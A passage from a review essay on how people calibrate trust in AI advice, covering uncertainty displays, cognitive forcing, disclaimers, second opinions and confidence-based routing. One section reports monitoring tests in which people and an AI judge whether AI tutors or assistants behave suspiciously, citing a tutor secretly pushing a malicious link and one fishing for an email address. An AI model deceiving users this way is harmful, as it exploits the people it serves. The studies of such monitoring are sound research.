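Designers have therefore tried to show uncertainty visually, for example by marking the doubtful parts of an answer. *More is not better*, a study of such cues by Ojewale and colleagues (2026, cited in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, 2026), describes trust calibration as fragile. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks at different levels of detail and found a different problem with each. Marks on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more but did not help them catch more of its errors. Marks on the relations stated in the answer made people consult outside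 sources less. People may have treated the unmarked parts as already checked, which would be a mistake unless the marks catch nearly every error.

Displaying uncertainty can also make people less confident for no benefit. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people planning nurses' shifts were less confident in their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty. Their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task.

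The cause of the uncertainty should matter too. *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty due to randomness in the data from uncertainty due to gaps in the AI's knowledge. A loan model faces the first kind when two applicants with identical files turn out differently, and the second when its training data includes few applicants of a certain type. Telling people about either kind reduced their reliance on the AI's predictions, but messages about randomness reduced it more. Messages about gaps in knowledge should usually have the larger effect, because a loan officer may have the knowledge the model lacks, but she can't predict a partly random outcome any better than the model can.

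Whether people can use a score depends on the model that produces it. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, probabilities seemed to help with the puzzles but did not improve accuracy on the logic questions. The model spread its probabilities over several options when it was likely to be wrong on a puzzle, but on the logic questions it often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not the answer was right.

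Where the probabilities were informative, following a simple rule would have been more accurate than letting people decide how to use them. Cohen and colleagues calculated from the puzzle data that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the system had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and had otherwise used the participant's answer. People who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves were 60.5% accurate. They did not test the rule in a separate experiment or apply it to the logic questions, where the model's confidence was so high for nearly all of its answers that the rule would have left people little to decide.

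### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

A track record is information about a system's past results. It is usually a single figure for overall accuracy, meant to correct people's general opinion of the system. A more specific track record gives the system's accuracy on similar past cases. For a self-employed applicant, the bank could show the model's 50% accuracy on self-employed applicants instead of its 70% overall accuracy.

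*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared the two forms, along with a confidence score, in an experiment with 272 people. Participants used census details such as age, education and working hours to decide whether a person earned more or less than $80,000. They did 10 practice cases and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right on 80% of cases.

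To find similar cases, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to predict the AI's mistakes. This model sorted people into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, and the display showed the AI's accuracy within the person's group. The AI was a large collection of trees of such questions, and its confidence score was the average probability that the trees gave to its answer. For half of the AI's mistakes, the researchers chose cases in which both displayed figures were misleadingly high.

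The table gives the average scores and the odds of following the AI, relative to people who saw only its suggestion. A figure of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| Shown with the AI's suggestion | Score | Odds of following: AI right | Odds: AI wrong, display low | Odds: AI wrong, display high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
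| Confidence score | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

(For people who saw only the overall accuracy, nothing was high or low, and the last two columns refer to the same cases.)

Stating the AI's overall accuracy raised the odds that people followed its suggestions by about a third, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. Only the increase for right suggestions was statistically significant, but the pattern is what one would expect if the statement made people more willing to follow the AI in general. With the more specific displays, people followed more of the right suggestions and fewer of the wrong ones shown with a low number, but they also followed more of the wrong ones shown with a high number.

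The gains in accuracy were modest. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 80%, and people without AI scored 78.0%. People who saw the confidence score or the similar-case display did significantly better than people without AI, by between one and two correct answers out of 40. However, the researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so this comparison is less reliable than the figures for following the AI, which compare randomly assigned groups.

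*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article for doctors by most of the same authors, describes the result more favourably. It calls accuracy on similar cases "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". In the original data, however, showing this accuracy made people more likely to follow a wrong suggestion in those cases. It misled them less than the confidence score did, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence score led to slightly better decisions overall. The article's claim that a statement of overall accuracy did not improve decisions is better supported.

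The paper's advice to doctors also extrapolates from online volunteers guessing incomes. The volunteers learned the right answer after each of the 50 cases, so they could find out how far to trust the display, whereas doctors may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, if they ever do.

Accuracy on similar cases also depends on what counts as similar. If the bank separates self-employed applicants with less than two years of accounts from the others, the 50% figure might become 20% and 80%. If it keeps dividing, each group will soon contain so few past applicants that its figure mostly reflects chance. The second model in Behzad and colleagues' study predicted the first one's mistakes only 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, even with many thousands of cases to learn from.

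### Information that separates right answers from wrong ones

Suppose an AI gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and a display marks 20 of the 100 as doubtful. If 12 of the marked answers are wrong and 8 are right, a marked answer has a 40% chance of being right and an unmarked one has a 90% chance, so a supervisor can treat the two groups differently. If only 4 of the marked answers are wrong and 16 are right, both groups are 80% right. People who take the mark seriously in this second case will trust the marked answers less and the others more, with no benefit.

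In general, the odds that an answer is right, once a supervisor has seen a display, are

odds before × (how often right answers get this display ÷ how often wrong answers get it).

A display helps her tell right answers from wrong ones only if the ratio in brackets differs from 1. The ratio is always 1 for a statement of overall accuracy, because every answer gets the same statement. It is also close to 1 for the fluency and length of an explanation if the model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. This is why longer explanations raised people's confidence in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment without improving their judgement. For a model's internal confidence, the ratio is far from 1 on some tasks and near 1 on others, as with the puzzles and the logic questions.

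Whether the content of an explanation helps calibrate trust depends on the reader. Flawed steps appear more often in arguments for wrong answers than for right ones, but this helps only readers who notice the flaws. The same explanation can therefore help an officer who checks it against the accounts and mislead a colleague who judges it by its style.

The bank can estimate the ratio for a number or a mark from old cases before any officer sees the display. If low numbers are no more common among the model's past mistakes than among its correct scores, the display can't help officers tell the two apart, and the bank can drop it without running an experiment. If low numbers are more common among the mistakes, the bank still needs a trial with its own officers, because they may misread an informative number or have no better judgement to turn to when it is low.

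## Does making people think first, or training them, calibrate their trust?

A display that shows when the model is likely to be wrong doesn't help a loan officer who ignores it and follows every score. So researchers have also tried to change how people use AI advice, by making them think before they can follow it or by teaching them when to doubt it.

### How cognitive forcing works

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists early forms such as checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos adapted the idea to AI advice.

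Buçinca and colleagues start from dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions with quick mental shortcuts and analyse only a few carefully, because analysis takes effort. They think that users form a general impression of how competent the AI is and decide whether to follow it on that basis, rather than examining each explanation as designers assume. Explanations may improve that impression even when nobody reads them closely.

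They tested three ways to interrupt this habit. In a bank, they would work as follows:

- **Answer first.** The officer reads the file and records her decision. Only then does she see the model's score, and she can change her mind. If the two disagree, she has a reason to find out why.
- **Wait.** She opens the file, but the score takes 30 seconds to appear. She may form a view of her own in the meantime.
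- **Ask for the advice.** The score stays hidden until she clicks a button, on the theory that she will think harder about advice she has requested.

Only the first design makes her commit to an answer. With the others, she can wait out the 30 seconds without thinking about the question, or click the button at once.

In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI gave the right advice on 75% of the meals and overlooked the main source of carbohydrates on the rest. The table shows how well people picked out the ingredient.

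| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | – | about 72% | about 67% |

(The last row is a calculation from the first two, using the fact that the AI was right about three meals in four.)

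Forcing people to think first made them follow 16 percentage points fewer of the wrong suggestions and only about 5 points fewer of the right ones, so they seem to have become somewhat better at telling the two apart. Accuracy hardly changed because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the small loss on right suggestions nearly cancelled the large gain on wrong ones. When the replacement ingredient had to be correct too, people were no longer better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They followed 26% of the wrong suggestions with forcing and 30% without it, and about 41% of the right ones with forcing and 46% without it.

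Forcing people to think also left most of the harm from the AI's mistakes in place. When the AI was wrong about a meal, people who had no AI were right nearly twice as often as people who had been forced to think.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The evidence for this is correlational. The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. On average, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but their preference for the simpler ones (3.78 against 3.62 on a five-point scale) could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly in effectiveness or ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that the strictest one works best or annoys people most.

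The paper also concludes that forcing people to think helps those who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't. When the AI was wrong, the two groups improved about equally at picking out the ingredient (by 21 and 17 points). The conclusion depends on the full answer, where the gains were 9 and 3 points and only the 9-point gain was statistically significant.

### Physicians with a failing AI

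In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the answer-first design on 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students. The physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made its advice worse after every ten recordings. Half saw the advice before they heard each recording. The others listened and answered first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer.

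| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Physicians' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | Above 60%, but below their unaided accuracy |
| 21–30 | 50% | Above 50%, but below their unaided accuracy |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58%, also below their unaided accuracy |

The answer-first group's unaided accuracy, measured by its first answers, did not get significantly worse over the four blocks. In the last block, 52% of this group's final answers were correct, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the advice first. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so the answer-first group followed it 48% of the time and the other group 35%. Answering first gave physicians an independent view, but they often abandoned a correct one when the AI contradicted it.

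The study is better evidence that making people answer first failed to help than that it did harm. The difference between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks, but comparing the two averages in the last block gives a p-value of about .09. Over the whole experiment, the groups were about equally accurate.

Only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked whether it had changed. Average trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. The answer-first group also lost confidence in its own first answers before it lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to blame themselves for disagreements with the AI. If so, answering first protects people only when they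 believe their own answer could be better than the AI's.

The physicians worked in a laboratory on one small part of a diagnosis, without a patient or other clinical information. The AI also failed faster and more completely than most real systems would, and always in the same order. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so it's unclear how much of the result was due to the mismatch. Because that block contained no correct advice, it shows how readily physicians overrode the AI, but not whether they could tell its good advice from bad. Overriding the AI more often would not always have helped, since in the first block the physicians did worse than they would have by accepting all its advice.

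### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Other designs leave the advice in view but make people work harder to use it, or warn them about it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson compared three of these in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two hard questions from the law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then received advice written by GPT-4o, some of it good and some bad, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The others saw it in one of three forms:

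- **Disclaimer.** A fixed sentence at the end reminded people to verify the information.
- **Highlighting.** Red and pink marks showed words to which the model had given a low probability.
- **Hidden answer.** The advice argued for an option without naming it, or left out the last step of the calculation for the jar.

In the table, bad advice is advice that would not have improved a person's first answer. For the jars, any move towards the AI's estimate counts as accepting it.

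| | Law: bad advice accepted | Law: good advice rejected | Jars: bad advice accepted | Jars: good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 85% | 9% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 78% | 9% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 77% | 7% |
| Hidden answer | 37% | 42% | 57% | 33% |

Answering first achieves little by itself. The group in the first row did so and still accepted more than half of the bad advice on the law questions.

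Highlighting and hidden answers significantly reduced over-reliance on the law questions. People also rejected more good advice, though that increase could be due to chance. For the jars, hiding the answer made people reject much more of both the bad and the good advice, and both effects were significant. Under a stricter definition, advice counts as accepted only if people moved more than halfway towards it. By that measure, the group with hidden answers accepted 45% of the good estimates and 45% of the bad ones, so they were no longer telling the two apart. Some may have skipped the advice because they didn't want to do the sum.

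The disclaimer was the only design that significantly improved discrimination, and it did so only on the logic questions. This is surprising because the same sentence appeared with both good and bad advice, so it gave people no information about which was which. It may have helped by prompting people to check the argument, which they could do on the logic questions but not on the jars, where they had only a photograph to check against. But the result has a p-value of .04 and is one of 36 comparisons in the same table, so it may be a fluke. None of the three designs significantly changed accuracy on either task.

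The three designs also had inconsistent effects on confidence. On the law questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the AI than after they had made the right choice. This was clearest with highlighting. With the disclaimer, people who switched to the AI's answer gained less confidence when that answer was bad, as they should. With hidden answers, confidence matched the quality of people's choices better on the jars but not on the law questions. All three designs made people rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made them rate it as less accurate.

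Bo and colleagues point out that a fixed disclaimer may also lose its effect once people have seen it many times. A better warning would appear mainly where the AI is weak. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as matching scrutiny to the accuracy of each recommendation. That requires a system that can predict its own mistakes, which again raises the problem of finding informative confidence scores.

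### Second opinions

A second adviser could help people spot an AI's mistakes by disagreeing when it is wrong. Lu, Wang and Yin tested this in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), with three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the first, 428 people judged 20 reviews with help from an AI that was wrong about five. Some also saw another person's opinion, chosen from people who had agreed with the AI often, about half the time or seldom.

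People who saw second opinions followed the AI less, both when it was wrong and when it was right. The drop was about twice as large when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, and accuracy did not change significantly. When a second adviser who usually agreed with the AI disagreed with it, the odds that people followed the AI fell by about 70% if the AI was right and about 68% if it was wrong. People treated disagreement as a reason to doubt the AI, but could not tell which adviser was mistaken.

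Some of the second opinions were also poor. The advisers who seldom agreed with the AI disagreed with it on about 14 of the 20 reviews. Since the AI was wrong about only five, at least nine of those 14 disagreements were mistaken. A second opinion helps people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones only if it disagrees with the AI more often when the AI is wrong, and the second adviser has to be fairly good for that to make a useful difference. The pattern was the same in the second experiment, when the researchers said the second opinion came from another AI.

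In the third experiment, people could choose to ask for a second opinion. Among all participants, the trade-off was much the same. Those who asked at least once followed less of the AI's wrong advice without rejecting more of its right advice, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues compared them with similar people who had no such option, but because participants chose whether to ask, this is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups. Still, it suggests that the bank should send a file to a second officer when the first one is in doubt, instead of attaching a colleague's opinion to every file.

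### Training and feedback

Training aims to prepare people before the task so that they need no reminder or delay during it. Lu and colleagues cite several studies in which such training reduced inappropriate reliance, but note that lessons in AI literacy worked only for some kinds of people. Evidence from medicine is still limited. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot course for second-year medical students, notes that few studies have measured automation bias at this stage of training.

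Physicians with general training in AI can still be misled by its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which physicians could choose to consult a language model. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, each physician diagnosed six cases, and half of the physicians received AI suggestions with deliberate errors in three of those cases. They scored 73.3% on average, while those who received only correct suggestions scored 84.9%. If the errors lowered accuracy only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 23 percentage points.

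The trial can't support the newsletter's conclusion that education is not the problem, because all of the physicians had received training. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. Part of the gap may also exist because correct suggestions helped the other group, since neither group worked without AI.

Practice with feedback has clearer effects. When students in the experiments of Jones and colleagues learned the right answer after each conversation, they quickly worked out which chatbot to trust. In the first conversation, the chatbot that was always right persuaded 80% of the students who disagreed with it, and by the fourth it persuaded 95%. For the chatbot that was always wrong, the share fell from 56% to 35%.

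Feedback brought students' trust closer to the chatbot's overall record, but it didn't help them judge its arguments. In the fifth conversation, chatbots arguing for the right answer persuaded 76% of students and those arguing for the wrong one persuaded 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The students' accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when students had started out very confident of their answer, which suggests that people need some knowledge of the subject to tell a good argument from a bad one.

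The loan officer would find even the first lesson hard to learn, because she may wait years to see a loan default and seldom finds out when she was wrong to refuse one.

### Deliberate exposure to errors

An employer could provide faster feedback by planting errors and telling people afterwards which ones they missed. Telling them seems to be the important part. Schlicker and colleagues' physicians received 20 wrong recommendations across 40 recordings, but they were never told the correct diagnosis, and most never noticed the decline. Even evidence against the AI may not be enough. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) conclude in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians, like other people, have trouble learning from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

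Planted errors can also test reviewers. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound study, Neely (2026) proposes that any company relying on human review should plant known errors and measure how often reviewers catch them. This would expose a reviewer who approves everything, but not one who rejects everything.

Planting errors can also raise the catch rate without improving anyone's skill, since people become more suspicious when errors are common. In the signal detection example, the officer's best catch rate was 78% when 1% of the scores were wrong and 92% when 5% were. If the bank plants enough errors to reach 5% and she adjusts to them, she will catch more errors but also reject 14% of the correct scores instead of about 4%. The bank has to compare her sensitivity (d′) before and after the exercise to find out whether she has learned anything from it.

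## Does a method that works once carry over to other tasks and people?

If an exercise makes a bank's officers better at spotting planted errors, the bank has evidence that it works for those officers, with that model and those files. The same exercise may not help another bank, or the bank's own staff after the model changes. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a promising method for checking facts, and repeated tests of it have shown how quickly a method's effect can change.

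### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues wanted more accurate ratings of whether AI-written sentences are true, because developers use such ratings to train and evaluate models. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels.

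The researchers then built an AI rater that split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict of accurate or inaccurate. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, threw out the badly formatted runs and kept the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 24 of 32 usable runs, the confidence was 75%.

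The AI rater judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Online workers without special training in fact-checking judged 75.1% correctly on their own, and 80.6% when the researchers took a majority vote of several workers on each sentence.

Although the AI was better overall, the workers were better on the sentences where its confidence was low. Confidence-based routing uses this difference by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and giving the other cases to people. The loan officer's colleague who followed the model on salaried applicants and judged the self-employed himself used a similar rule. With routing, the system applies the rule, so nobody has to decide in each case whether to trust the AI.

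If s is the share of cases that go to people, h is people's accuracy on those cases and a is the AI's accuracy on the same cases, then

gain over the AI alone = s × (h − a).

Jain and colleagues set the threshold at 62%, which sent 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total, to people. On these, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. This raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points (0.146 × 10.8), to 89.3%. The researchers picked the threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

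### Showing evidence without a verdict

Seeing some of the AI's work might help people do even better on the 280 doubtful sentences, or it might make them do worse, since the AI was less accurate than they were on these sentences. Jain and colleagues compared ten separate groups of about 72 workers each. One group had no assistance. Six saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning (with the evidence for it), its verdict and its confidence. One saw only search results, and another also saw the quotations that the AI had selected from them as evidence. The last group saw a "debate", which paired an AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate with another that it was inaccurate.

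The table shows how often individual workers were right.

| Shown to the worker | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure is a calculation from the other two in its row.)

Evidence alone was the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the evidence raised accuracy by about 7 more points when the AI was right, but lowered it by about 19 points when the AI was wrong. This is consistent with the verdict making people follow the AI more often without helping them decide when to follow it.

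The results likely differ because a quotation can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues note that the search results and quotations may have been sound in many cases where the AI's verdict was wrong. Their measure of over-reliance is also more lenient than the usual one, because it counts only harm compared with working alone. Workers who saw the evidence still misjudged more than a third of the sentences that the AI got wrong.

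Workers who saw the debate did not over-rely on the AI as those who saw a single argument and verdict did, but they were no more accurate than unaided workers even when the AI was right. They therefore under-relied on the AI more than the single-argument group did, and their overall accuracy was 64.9%, significantly below that of the evidence group. They may have ignored the arguments. This is weak evidence against debate in general, because the debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

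Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with a larger group to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The combined system used this group's votes on the doubtful sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the doubtful sentences went to unaided workers. This is a rare case of complementarity on a realistic task where the AI is better than people overall.

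### The same raters after practice

Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may come from practice rather than the evidence display. The unaided votes came from the first round, but the larger group was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of its members had already practised the task. A third round of experiments, with about 470 workers in each of four groups, gives a better comparison.

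By then, unaided workers were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 doubtful ones they scored 74.1%, slightly more than the earlier group had scored with the evidence. Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, which included evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

| Who rated the doubtful sentences in the third round | Accuracy of the combined system |
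|---|---|
| Nobody (AI alone) | 87.7% |
| Workers without assistance | 90.3% |
| Workers with evidence | 90.5% |
| Workers with the fullest display | 88.9% |

Routing still worked, and even workers with the worst display did better than the AI alone. The extra benefit of the evidence shrank to 0.2 points. The third round's total is not strictly comparable with the 91.3% total, because the third round had fewer ratings per sentence, which makes a majority vote less accurate.

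Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, including practice on other teams' fact-checking tasks. That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign who practised, and weaker workers may have dropped out between rounds. Either way, an employer that had adopted the evidence display after the second round would have been using something that no longer helped. It would also have lost time, since every form of assistance had made workers slower.

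### The same idea on nine sources of questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether routing would work beyond fact-checking. The study is not fully independent of the earlier one, because Rishub Jain, the first author of that study, also led this one. The researchers collected 1,886 items from nine sources and compared 420 online workers with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They dropped one source because the AI was right 98.3% of the time, which left almost nothing for people to correct. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the thresholds and tested routing on the other 952.

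| Source and kind of item | Test items | People (majority vote) | AI | AI with routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search: factual questions | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY: questions on long texts | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench: reasoning puzzles | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert-level questions | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
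| Hidden Agenda: is this AI tutor suspicious? | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies: is this AI adviser suspicious? | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena: is this AI assistant suspicious? | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

Routing raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, which is four more correct answers out of 952. Three of the four were in FACTS Search, the source most like the original fact-checking task. The researchers chose the study's size expecting routing to help about as much as it had before. They estimate that their test had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the true gain could be zero or somewhat larger than 0.4 points.

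The gain was small partly because the AI was wrong and the majority vote right on only 8.9% of items. A router that always chose correctly between the two would have reached about 78%.

The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to those items. Xu and colleagues examined a subset of 122 test items on which the AI was least sure of its answers. The majority vote was right on 35.2% of them and the AI on 37.7%, so h − a was negative, and sending them all to people would have lowered accuracy. Low confidence mostly picked out questions that were hard for both the AI and people, whereas in the fact-checking study it had picked out sentences that were hard for the AI but easier for people.

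On the three sources about suspicious behaviour, the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, however the researchers calculated confidence (the area under the curve was about 0.5). This was a missed opportunity, because people and the AI tended to notice different things. In Hidden Agenda, people caught an assistant that steered the conversation towards obtaining a researcher's email address, while the AI caught suspicious links presented as educational resources.

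### Two other kinds of assistance

Xu and colleagues also tried two methods of helping people with the low-confidence items. The first showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The second broke the question into smaller ones, asked people to answer those the AI was unsure about, and had the AI combine the results. Neither method showed people evidence while hiding the AI's conclusions, as the evidence display does. The study is therefore a new test of routing, but it doesn't show whether the evidence display would work on these tasks.

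Showing two answers raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about what the AI achieved alone. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% when the AI's main answer was right and from 19.3% to 24.6% when it was wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. But the evidence display had produced the same pattern, which Jain and colleagues called ideal: a significant gain of 8.0 points where the AI was right and a non-significant gain of 2.5 where it was wrong. They count over-reliance only when people do worse than they would have alone, and by that standard showing two answers did not cause it either. Xu and colleagues also have some evidence that people adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time when its main answer was wrong, and that those who did were right less often than those who rejected both (22.0% against 28.9%).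 This supports their interpretation, but people chose for themselves whether to reject the suggestions, and those who rejected them may have known more to begin with.

As one would expect, the assistance helped mainly where the AI was right. A correct suggestion can turn a hard search into an easy check, for example by pointing a reader of a long story to the relevant passage. When the suggestion is wrong, the reader has to notice the error and then find the answer without help, and unaided people correctly answered fewer than one in five of these questions. Xu and colleagues also found signs that people settled on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

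Breaking questions into parts had very different effects on different tasks. The samples are tiny, so the table shows how many items the majority vote got right.

| Low-confidence items | Without assistance | Question in parts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (20) | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY (16) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (11) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond (12) | 6 | 1 | 4 |
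| Three suspicious-behaviour sources (17) | 9 | 0 | 14 |

The method suits factual questions that require several separate lookups. On QuALITY, the AI passed almost none of the smaller questions to people, so most of the improvement came from the AI's own answers. The science questions required people to consider several constraints together. On some of them, the AI was confident about every part and asked people nothing, but its final answer was wrong.

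The method failed completely on suspicious behaviour because the AI split the wrong question into smaller ones. In one conversation, an AI tutor giving gardening advice was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The system produced ten smaller questions about weeds, plants and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A better prompt might fix this fault, but a designer who had tested the method only on factual questions would not have known about it.

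### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. A meta-analysis like this can show whether these two studies are unusual. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

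The second result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One experiment in the collection shows this especially clearly because it varied the task while keeping the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
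|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A researcher would have reported success after testing the method only on the birds and failure after testing it only on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's answer. Their explanation fits both rows, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

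In an update to the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, again found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.35). Almost all the studies in the update were new, and all were of generative AI. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers made small checks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have been a sign that results were improving as AI got better.

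The first figure is based on 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The second is based on only 171 comparisons, because most experimenters never measured how well the AI did alone. Excluding eight unusual experiments out of 54 shrinks the second figure to −0.20.

For someone choosing a method, the spread of the results matters more than the average. The researchers estimate that more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. Among the features they examined, they found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The update also linked explanations to larger improvements over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. These findings come from comparing different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of features they examined, so a designer can treat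 them as ideas to test. The mixed results of breaking questions into parts also suggest this caution.

Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. This does not mean that remedies succeeded in seven of 18 studies, because the negative influences include difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the AI, which are not remedies. The positive influences include second opinions, partly because of experiments by Lu and colleagues in which people followed less wrong advice but also less right advice. Since 20 of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies used novices, even a clear majority of positive results would be weak evidence about loan officers or doctors.

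### Differences between people

Novices and experts may need opposite remedies. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) summarises research in which novices tend to over-rely on AI because they are worse at detecting errors, while experts may under-rely on it. An interface that makes people more sceptical could therefore help novices but make experts reject correct advice more often.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) raises the same possibility for systems that decline to answer some questions. Abstaining might make people who consider themselves experts more willing to accept the AI's other answers, and other people less willing. The self-described experts might then rely on the AI more appropriately, while the others might lose guidance they need.

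Even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram study followed many wrong suggestions, so experience doesn't always lead to under-reliance. An employer therefore can't tell from job titles alone whether its staff rely on AI too much or too little. The type of participant also seems to affect how much AI helps, since online crowdworkers gained less from it than other participants in the update by Vaccaro and colleagues.

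### Stakes and the effort of checking

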